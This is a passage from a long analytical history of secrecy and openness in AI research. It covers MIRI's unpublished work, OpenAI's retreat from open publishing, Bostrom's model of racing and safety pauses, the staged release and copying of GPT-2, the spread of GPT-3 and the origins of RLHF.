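MIRI did publish some other research in 2020, including work on Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism. Cartesian frames describe an agent mathematically without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. But most of MIRI's smaller projects were also secret, and it warned that the published work was not typical of its research as a whole.

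The employee who answered donors in 2025, speaking personally, called MIRI's older published research a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. The employee also thought that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The contrast between the published work and the secret push is weak evidence against secrecy, because the projects differed in many other ways and because secret research, however good, cannot influence outsiders.

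### From secret research to public warning

In 2023 MIRI changed course again, and by 2024 it was putting policy and communications ahead of research. Its leaders thought technical safety work was very unlikely to succeed in time, and they had found the public more willing to listen than they expected. After the release of ChatGPT, an article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs was the most-read page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. By the end of 2024 MIRI had built up new teams for communications and technical governance research, and was describing its "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" (MIRI 2024). A book for the general public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed in 2025.

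One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that technical evidence would persuade governments and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. An outside critic feared that MIRI would discourage people from doing technical research without influencing politicians.

The change affected both the sharing and the withholding. MIRI now spreads warnings as widely as it can, but has no safety method to publish alongside them. It once tried to keep its own ideas from people building general AI, but now wants governments to stop those people and has drafted a treaty to that end.

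### What the secret programme can teach

MIRI has provided only some of the data Clark hoped for. Its experience shows that a small group with loyal donors can keep most of its research secret for years and still pay its staff. Its admission of failure is also credible, because MIRI depends on donations and had little to gain by exaggerating it. But the admission does not show whether the withheld ideas were dangerous, and their possible danger was the main reason for treating them differently from other unfinished research.

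The secrecy probably did little to delay AGI. The leading companies have made their progress with large neural networks trained by gradient descent, the method MIRI was trying to replace. By Soares's account, MIRI's alternatives were not going to sort pictures of cats any time soon. A rival who stole the files in 2018 would have had to abandon a working method for one that MIRI could not get to work. This is an inference from later events, though, and some unpublished idea may have been more useful than the programme as a whole.

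No one can tell, either, whether outsiders have since reached the same results independently. Historians could measure GCHQ's lead in cryptography only because the agency eventually released its papers. Publishing an account of what went wrong could also help safety, even if MIRI withheld the most sensitive details. If the approach was wrong for some deep reason, other safety researchers could avoid spending years on it, and if MIRI merely carried it out badly, someone else might do better.

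MIRI could settle some of these questions without publishing anything. It could let a few outside researchers read the files in confidence and report whether the ideas would have helped anyone build AGI in 2018 and whether anyone has published them since.

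## OpenAI's founding promise of openness and Bostrom's analysis of it

While MIRI was still deciding case by case what to publish, OpenAI set out to build AGI in the open. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched it as a non-profit in December 2015 with a small team of researchers and engineers. They feared AGI, but thought it would be safer for many people to have AI than for one company to control it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), apparently the first academic paper on the question, favoured some kinds of openness much more than others. By then OpenAI's founders had privately agreed to become less open as AGI approached.

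### What OpenAI promised

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" as papers, blog posts or code, and that it would share any patents with the world. OpenAI did not mention what it would do with a dangerous result, though the founders had discussed this. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email Altman sent Musk three weeks before the launch, in which he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

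The founders' main public reason for openness was that it would spread power. Altman had told Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small group could have an AI superpower.

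The argument for openness is that a developer who keeps its methods secret may end up with the only AGI and use it to dominate everyone else. If the developer publishes its methods, many people will have systems of similar strength and can restrain anyone who misuses one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, made this last point in answers he drafted for *Wired* in March 2016. Goertzel and Pitt had already distrusted secretive elites in 2012, but Musk treated wide access as a defence in itself.

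Openness also helped with hiring. Musk wrote that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract top talent, and OpenAI was competing with companies that paid far more. Researchers, especially young ones, like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do. Hiring therefore gave OpenAI a reason to be open that was unrelated to safety and would weaken once it could attract people in other ways.

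### Three ways openness matters

Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He thought almost any increase in openness would do good in the near term, since software costs next to nothing to copy. A law that forced every company to share might slow progress by making research less profitable. But a single laboratory that chose to share would probably speed progress up, although in one economic model such sharing discourages so much private research that progress slows.

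Bostrom asked how openness would affect two problems in the long term. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to get the people and institutions that such systems empower to use them for the common good. MIRI worked mainly on the control problem, while Musk's argument was mostly about the political one.

Openness may affect both problems by making AGI arrive sooner. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mostly about people alive today has a reason to hurry if AGI could greatly extend lives. An early superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as a war fought with engineered germs. But safety researchers would have less time. Bostrom expected them to publish most of their work anyway, so a general move towards openness would speed up other AI research more than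 theirs. He gave these effects little weight because he doubted that a bit more openness would change the date of AGI by much.

Bostrom was more worried that openness would make the race closer. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. The leader would then lose its lead if it stopped for safety work or used a safety method that made its system much less effective, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. He therefore thought that, of the two harms in the argument for selective publicity, help for careless builders mattered more than an earlier AGI.

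Finally, openness lets more people take part. Outsiders can examine a project's safety, and governments can prepare for what is coming.

### A six-month pause

In Bostrom's example of a closer race, a safety method takes six months to design, install and test after the rest of the AI works. Some of this work may have to wait until the system exists because it depends on the system's details.

Suppose a careful company is nine months ahead of a rival that will switch on its AGI as soon as it can. The company can stop, spend six months on safety and still launch three months before the rival. But if the company had published its methods and this had cut its lead to three months, the rival would launch when the safety work was only half done.

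Publication does this particular harm only if it takes the lead from above six months to below it. If *S* is the time that the safety work takes, *L* the lead under secrecy and *d* the part of the lead that publication gives away, the harm occurs when

*L* ≥ *S* > *L* − *d*.

A company twenty months ahead could give away six months of its lead and still pause, but a four-month lead would have been too short for a pause even if the company had kept everything secret.

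| Situation | Lead | Safety work | Time to finish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful leader withholds its methods | 9 months | 6 months | Yes, with 3 to spare |
| Careful leader publishes them | 3 months | 6 months | No |
| Careful leader withholds them, but rivals learn much of the content anyway | 5 months | 6 months | No |
| Careful leader publishes them, and outsiders' safety research shortens the work | 3 months | 2 months | Yes, with 1 to spare |
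| Careless leader | Any | None planned | It does not pause |

In the third case, secrecy fails because rivals rediscover the methods, steal them or hire people who know them. The company has given up the benefits of publishing and still cannot pause. Bostrom noted that staff and interns changing employers is an important way ideas spread. The fourth case shows why a leader might want safety research to be public even if it keeps its other methods secret. If public research shortens the pause it needs, it can manage with a smaller lead.

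If the leader is careless, keeping its methods secret does nothing for safety, and publishing them would not help much either. A careful company nine months behind would have to gain fifteen months on the leader to get the six-month lead it needs before it could pause, and reading the leader's papers can at best bring it level. The leader's publishing might keep the careless company from having the only AGI, which matters for the political problem. But if the careful company in second place publishes its own methods, it may help the careless one finish sooner.

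The case for secrecy therefore depends on whether the leading company is careful, and companies are poor judges of their own carefulness. Bostrom remarked, about a related argument, that most groups probably think they are exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

The number of rivals also matters, because a single developer that skips safety work is enough to cause harm. Publication that helps more developers get close to the lead can therefore be dangerous even if most of them are responsible, as in the unilateralist's curse.

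### Would wide access prevent domination?

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. He was much less sure that openness would produce a safe balance of power.

Publishing an algorithm does not give everyone equal power, because not everyone has the means to use it. Once the algorithms are public, the developers with the most computing resources have the advantage, and these will tend to be rich companies and governments. Some people might welcome this if they would rather see AGI in the hands of existing powers than of whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough.

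Openness could also help a very small group win. In a simple model from Bostrom's notes, building AGI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A lone researcher who works for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all *k* ideas with probability *p*^*k*. For a group of *n* people who share their ideas, *rn* replaces *r*.

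Suppose *ry* is 0.1 and the group has ten members. If AGI takes only one idea, the group is about seven times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it takes three ideas and nobody outside the group shares any, the group is about 290 times as likely to succeed. But if the first two ideas are already public, the group is again only about seven times as likely. So if enough computing power is already available and only one idea is missing, openness gives "a guy in a garage", as Bostrom put it, a much better chance of controlling the first AGI.

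A world with many AGIs has its own dangers. Wide access protects people only if defence is about as easy as attack. If anyone with an AGI could cheaply design a microbe that wrecks the natural environment, and protection remained very expensive, someone would probably release one eventually. The AGIs also might not restrain one another. Developers who copied the same published code could all copy the same flaw. Even if the AGIs did restrain one another, they might not protect people. Bostrom pointed out that competition among early humans did little for the other human-like species alive at the time.

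These are good objections to the idea that many AGIs would keep one another in check, but they do not remove the danger of a secretive developer misusing the only AGI. In *Clopen AI*, a response to this debate, Krakovna (2016) called the fear of concentrating such power justified and noted that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. Bostrom judged that a closer race was probably bad overall for someone trying to prevent human extinction. It looked better for someone concerned mainly with people alive now, since even a small share of the enormous wealth AGI might create would be far better for most of them than risking getting nothing.

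### What outsiders can see

Secrecy also keeps outside experts from checking a system's safety. It keeps them from making the system more capable too, so this is not a decisive argument for openness. But Bostrom thought that safety research might gain more from outside help, because a developer soon finds out if its system cannot do something but can go on believing that an untested system is safe. He drew a comparison with the dispute over making flu viruses more transmissible, in which the researchers doing the experiments and epidemiologists in a neighbouring field judged the danger differently.

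Outsiders, such as independent researchers and their funders, may also put more of their effort into safety, because a company profits from a more capable system but everyone shares the benefit of a safer one. Bostrom cautioned that researchers might still prefer capability work, which may be more enjoyable or a better way to show off their skill. He added that a group unusually devoted to safety could lose its focus by letting in people who are less devoted to it.

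### A verdict for each kind of openness

Since a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, Bostrom considered them separately.

| What the developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and analysis of risks | Good, if it does not reveal too much else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Rivals who trust the developer have less reason to hurry |
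| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may get worse |
| Scientific ideas, algorithms and code | Mostly good early, risky late | They spread useful technology but can remove the leader's chance to pause |
| Data | Much like code | Many data sets have only narrow uses, and some contain private information |

Together these conclusions come close to selective publicity, with the added claims that developers should be open about their aims and that the case for withholding science gets stronger as AGI approaches.

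The condition in the first row is hard to meet. Bostrom did not explain how an author could tell when a safety technique reveals "too much" about how to build AGI. This difficulty later led MIRI to keep even its safety theory secret.

Openness about capabilities can help or hurt in the six-month example. A leader that knows it is nine months ahead can pause with confidence, but one that learns a rival is only three months behind may decide to skip the safety work. In a simple model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average, even if the information does not help anyone design an AI. But a government that does not know what companies can build will struggle to intervene in time. Bostrom mentioned that a developer might disclose its capabilities only to selected audiences, though people disagree about whether to tell just officials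 and experts or the whole public.

### Openness that can be withdrawn

If AGI is far off, a laboratory's current research will probably have spread by the last stage of the race, whether or not the laboratory publishes it. The laboratory therefore loses little by sharing early work and can stop sharing later, but it has to recognise when the last stage is near. It may also find it harder to become closed than to become open, in which case it would have done better to start closed.

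A more basic problem with the plan is that competitors have little reason to rely on openness if the laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes. Openness might otherwise assure them that they will share in the benefits of AGI even if they lose the race, so that they feel less need to cut corners. Bostrom wrote that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment". A developer that keeps the option of closing may preserve its chance to pause, but it gives up much of the trust that openness could have earned.

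### OpenAI becomes less open

OpenAI's leaders chose to keep that option 22 days after the launch. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded them a message about open-sourcing AI. The sender, whose name is blacked out, warned that it might increase the danger and recommended a blog post called *Should AI Be Open?* Ilya Sutskever, the research director, summarised the post's argument: if AI can improve very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one.

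Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer. He explained that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

People who joined OpenAI or competed with it did not see this exchange until OpenAI (2024) published it to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. But the founders did not hide the idea completely. In his draft answers for *Wired*, which Musk approved, Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

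By 2017 competition had given the founders another reason to change course. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* record that in July Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI research group had about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, while OpenAI had 600. That month he also reported that DeepMind, another Google laboratory, had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to get its results. The next day Musk shared an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop".

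In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that OpenAI might be making things worse by doing open research without the money to compete. He argued that Google could copy any published advance almost at once and run it on far more computers. Bostrom had predicted that equal access to algorithms would have this effect, which was awkward for an organisation set up to be an alternative to Google. But one borrowed algorithm is not enough to tell how much OpenAI's papers helped Google. Karpathy was also arguing that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla.

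The same evening, Brockman played down a chart showing that Google dominated conference papers. "We don't encourage paper writing," he told Musk, just over two years after OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In the same email, he hoped that OpenAI's example would keep other developers "honest and open."

The founders had also begun to fear concentrated power inside OpenAI. In September 2017, during talks about turning it into a company, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over AGI, and that OpenAI existed to prevent such a dictatorship. Musk left the board in February 2018.

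### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI made its new position public in its Charter in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft, and Musk had answered, "Sounds fine." Clark (2018), the policy director who later commented on MIRI's secrecy, included the Charter in his testimony to Congress on 18 April.

In the Charter, OpenAI said that it still published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This is an almost pure case of selective publicity. OpenAI first tried it on a well-known system, the language model GPT-2, ten months later.

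The policy has a different effect at a company that is building AGI. When MIRI withheld an idea, hardly anyone could use it. OpenAI would go on using the methods it withheld, because its Charter also said that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. Its secrecy might therefore slow its rivals without slowing OpenAI. Whether this made the world safer depended on whether OpenAI was the careful leader in the six-month example.

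Readers of the Charter also could not tell how much of the secrecy would really be for safety. OpenAI gave only safety and security as reasons, but the emails show that its leaders had also worried about Google and money. The donors had announced $1 billion in 2015, but OpenAI later said the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. A laboratory that needs billions from investors has a strong commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

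Another promise in the Charter addressed the closer race more directly: if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Suppose such a project needs six months for safety work and is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops competing, the project has time for that work, even though nobody has kept anything secret. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the project deserved its help, so competitors had to take this promise on trust as well.

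Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its original mission failed in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A month earlier, Altman (2026) had repeated the founding argument in a new form in *Our principles*. He still wanted to keep a handful of companies from controlling superintelligence, and proposed to do so by putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He did not promise to publish research. People can do a great deal with a system they reach through a company's website, but they cannot use it to hold that company in check if the company can change the system or cut off their access.

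## GPT-2 and GPT-3: what partial publication delayed

In February 2019, ten months after publishing its Charter, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word in a text, so it can continue text that a user types. When OpenAI's researchers typed two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued them as a fluent news story that included an invented biologist from the University of La Paz.

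GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, are very weak by 2026 standards. Willison (2024) described a program that could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. The two models are still useful as history because researchers have studied how long others took to match them.

### What OpenAI released and held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. In February 2019 it published a paper, the smallest model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI was not worried about GPT-2 escaping control.

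OpenAI admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the risks. By May it was calling the plan a "staged release". It released the second-smallest model that month, the next in August and the full one in November. Meanwhile, four groups of university researchers studied the larger models under contract.

OpenAI's staff also wanted to practise caution before it became essential, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers. One senior employee described withholding the model as partly "a symbolic thing". The staff had also noticed a Google blog post in January that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar method. They expected Google to release its work in the usual way, so OpenAI had to act first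 if it wanted to influence how such models spread.

### What OpenAI reported about misuse

OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but nobody seemed to be writing code to do it. Most of those people knew little about machine learning. Press coverage of OpenAI's warning had apparently drawn their attention to GPT-2, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI could not see what the most skilled attackers, such as groups working for governments, were doing.

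The outside researchers found more cause for concern. A group at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest 6.72, and OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which was too low to rely on. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector in everyday use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

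In November 2019 OpenAI said that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This does not show that the staged release worked, because OpenAI would have seen just as little misuse if GPT-2 had never been dangerous. The public also had only the smaller models for most of the period the statement covered. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later became more sceptical of forecasts of harm. In a 2024 passage that Willison quoted, he called it "a big problem" to justify present policies by imagined future risks.

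### The copies

A staged release can delay the spread of a model only if nobody else publishes a similar one. Several groups built models like GPT-2 in 2019 and made different choices about what to release.

| Who built the model | When | What they released |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | May | Training code at once, the largest model to researchers who emailed, and then to everyone by September |
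| Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | Not the model, although he had planned to |
| NVIDIA (Megatron) | August | Training code, but not the model |
| Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University | August | The model and its training data |
| Salesforce (CTRL) | September | The model |

Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a model that wrote fake news so that its makers could learn to detect it. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the students collected their own by following the brief description in OpenAI's paper. On most tests their model did slightly worse than the full GPT-2 but better than anything OpenAI had released by then.

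In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training the model at about $50,000. Shevlane found that the project had used about $500,000 worth of computing over ten attempts, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. The students paid nothing, because Google donated the computing. By Gokaslan's account, Google wanted more research papers that used its chips, which gave it a commercial reason to help people copy a model that OpenAI considered too risky to release.

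The students wanted other researchers to build on the model, and they wanted to show that the delay was futile, since an attacker could do what they had done. They also argued that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Because OpenAI had withheld its training data, the students made a public substitute, which outlasted their model. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 public data sets on the website of Hugging Face, an AI company, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Gokaslan believes it became a standard because OpenAI never released the original.

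Leahy had spent about 200 hours on his copy, also with free computing from Google. He thought OpenAI was hoarding information, and a call with Clark about the dangers of disinformation did not fully persuade him otherwise. Then a researcher at MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI developers to get used to taking their time over releases before they had something dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the norm. His model turned out to be much weaker than he had thought, so his restraint mattered mostly as an example.

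Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 also chose not to release their larger models before OpenAI released its own, even though AI21 thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news. Shevlane suggests that companies find such restraint easier than universities do, because their managers worry about bad publicity and can block a release.

He judges the staged release a "partial success" because about four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the full GPT-2.

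### The critics' case

Many researchers had expected other groups to copy GPT-2 quickly. One professor told reporters that one person with enough computing power could do it within a month or two. Others said GPT-2 was only a small improvement on earlier models and accused OpenAI of exaggerating the model's importance for publicity. Its methods were familiar, but its writing was unusually coherent for the time. Shevlane points out that the inventors of a powerful new ability get both credit for it and responsibility for its risk, so a company that warns about its own work will usually seem to be boasting.

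Researchers also resented having to wait for a model that some journalists had already tried. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, thought the greatest danger was that defenders could not study the large models and would have no defense when attackers built their own. This was probably the best objection to OpenAI's approach. OpenAI had only four partner groups, and it could have given many more researchers supervised access without letting everyone download the model.

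OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

A staged release also fails if the later stages leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, online before it released the weights. Someone leaked them after 12 days, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

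### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

OpenAI called its plan an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and many of its critics also argued by analogy with software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought that both sides relied too much on this analogy. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but this isn't necessarily true of AI research.

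In their framework, the harm from publishing a result depends on whether attackers would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they can use it. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and expertise.

The benefit of publishing depends on whether a defence exists and how fast it can spread. Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. There is hardly any defence against nuclear weapons, and a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone protect against them.

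Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI is often more like the locks than like software. AI can imitate people, so an attacker can exploit social habits that are useful and hard to change. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update will change that. A detector might catch the fake, but someone would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would involve cost, surveillance and false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team discarded the articles that its detector recognised, the remaining ones were harder for it to detect.

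Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to people who are capable enough to use a result but not capable enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

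Here is an example with invented numbers. An amateur has a 5% chance of being able to use a paper and no chance of discovering its contents alone. For a small company the chances are 80% and 10%, and for a government laboratory they are 100% and 90%. Publishing the paper raises the amateur's chance of having a working method by 5 percentage points, the company's by 70 and the laboratory's by 10.

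Who benefits most from a publication depends on what is published. A new scientific idea matters most to experts who could almost have thought of it themselves. Code matters most to people who could not write it from the paper, and trained weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but withheld the large models, so it mainly held back people with little money or skill. Rival laboratories could read the paper and build their own models.

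### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. The Brown students gave this as one of their reasons, since theirs was not the only copy of GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that authors should ignore this argument and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because the other nine probably will, all ten results come out, even if every group would have preferred that nobody publish.

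This is good advice for a group whose example others will follow, as Hugging Face and AI21 followed OpenAI's. It is less convincing if some groups will publish regardless of what others do, because a group that holds back then gives up the benefits of publishing and prevents little harm. Researchers may also disagree about what the whole field should do. Salesforce's team thought releasing CTRL would help people defend against misuse, so it could have asked that question and still published.

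### From misuse to unsafe construction

The framework covers people who misuse AI deliberately, but much of the fear about AGI concerns builders who mean no harm. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the same questions apply to people who are careless or who put other goals ahead of safety. An author would ask whether publication makes such people more likely to build something dangerous, and whether it helps others prevent this. Unlike in cases of deliberate misuse, the fault lies in the technology itself, so researchers might correct it before they publish, or publish so that others can correct it.

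The analogy with AGI is only partial. Unlike an attacker, a careless builder doesn't want to defeat a safety method and may adopt one that adds little work or expense. But nobody yet knows how to make AGI safe, so the wait for a solution could last indefinitely. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out the wider effects of spreading technology, such as the closer race that worried Bostrom.

The Goldilocks zone is probably different too. The companies most likely to build AGI can write their own code and pay for their own training, but they may not know which methods are worth the money. GPT-3 shows how much finding out can help them.

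### How GPT-3 spread

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, but a similar design. The paper disclosed that design and many details of the training, but OpenAI kept the weights private. It let people use the model through an online interface so it could monitor their use and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

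In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how GPT-3 and eight similar models had spread. He reported in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* that the AI laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3, but published nothing about it for another year. The first successful reproduction of GPT-3 took 23 months. It was OPT-175B, which Facebook's owner, Meta, published in May 2022 and let approved researchers download. An independent group, EleutherAI, had also tried to reproduce GPT-3 but could not get enough computing power.

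Cottier concluded that the cost of computing was the main obstacle, followed by the shortage of engineers who knew how to train such large models.

| Cottier's best estimates | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

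The cost fell partly because chips improved and partly because researchers shared what they had learned. Meta used the Megatron code that NVIDIA had released when it built its own larger version of GPT-2.

GPT-2 was cheap enough to train that two students could copy it in six months, but GPT-3 cost so much that even a large company didn't copy it for almost two years. Withholding the weights therefore delays copying for longer when a model costs more to train, but only until someone publishes a similar one. By mid-2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a model much like GPT-3, and generate 150 million words in a day for about $240.

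The technical details in the GPT-3 paper seem to have mattered less than money. Cottier estimated that knowing all of a model's training settings would save a group replicating it about 8% of the compute. The lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, which had fewer resources, by about two months. This difference is consistent with the Goldilocks zone.

### Revealing a method and revealing that it works

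Cottier judges that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up the other projects most, followed by donated computing and then free software for training large models. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers they needed, so they could produce for themselves the weights that OpenAI withheld. Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful such models were, or how predictably they improved with size, until OpenAI revealed it.

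GPT-3 illustrated the danger Bostrom saw in demonstrations, which can help rivals even when they reveal no method. It mostly applied a known method at a much larger scale, so the main uncertainty was whether the extra scale was worth millions of dollars. Once OpenAI had shown that it was, rivals could work out most of the remaining details themselves.

OpenAI could not have kept GPT-3's abilities secret just by withholding the paper. Few people outside the field noticed GPT-3 until July 2020, when early users began to post examples of it writing working software. Companies that have sold reasoning models since 2024 have also revealed those models' abilities by letting people use them.

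Complete silence would probably have gained some time. Cottier guessed that, without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have found a model like GPT-3, or the research on scale behind it, for about six months, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. He estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner than it did, and that DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. DeepMind's silence hid Gopher completely, but other companies had already learned from GPT-3 that such models were worth building.

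These figures are rough because Cottier studied only one kind of model and many of his estimates span a factor of ten. DeepMind was also developing smaller predecessors of Gopher before it heard about GPT-3, so it might have reached the same point soon anyway. Even so, withholding GPT-3's weights did little to slow the companies best able to build something more powerful, though it kept the model from most people who might have misused it. This is evidence that a policy aimed at delaying AGI has to cover results as well as weights and code.

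Cottier recommended that leading developers discuss privately which insights to withhold. DeepMind, for example, had recently published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from, which cut the computing needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. Cottier gave private discussions only a 20% chance of persuading the leading developers to publish at least one fewer insight of that importance each year.

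## Safety publications that helped or attracted AGI builders

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor of GPT-3. Two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers who were worried about AGI had published in 2017. Under selective publicity, authors would spread a method like this as widely as possible. But safety publications may do harm by making AI more useful, drawing people into building AGI, or teaching AI systems to misbehave.

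### How human feedback trains a model

After its initial training, a language model only continues text. If a user types a question, the model may reply with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers use RLHF to train it to answer questions, usually in four steps.

1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
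2. The model produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people say which they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model discourages odd text that happens to score well.

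People only have to recognise a good answer, which is often easier than writing one or defining one in code. In the 2017 paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, without anyone writing a formula for one.

The lead author was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains that he wanted to get a basic method working before trying harder ones, in which AI systems would help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. An attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising, but colleagues finished a first project in 2019, and others later adapted the method for OpenAI's products. This safety method made a small model more useful to customers than a much larger one. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained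 this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

### Weeks or months?

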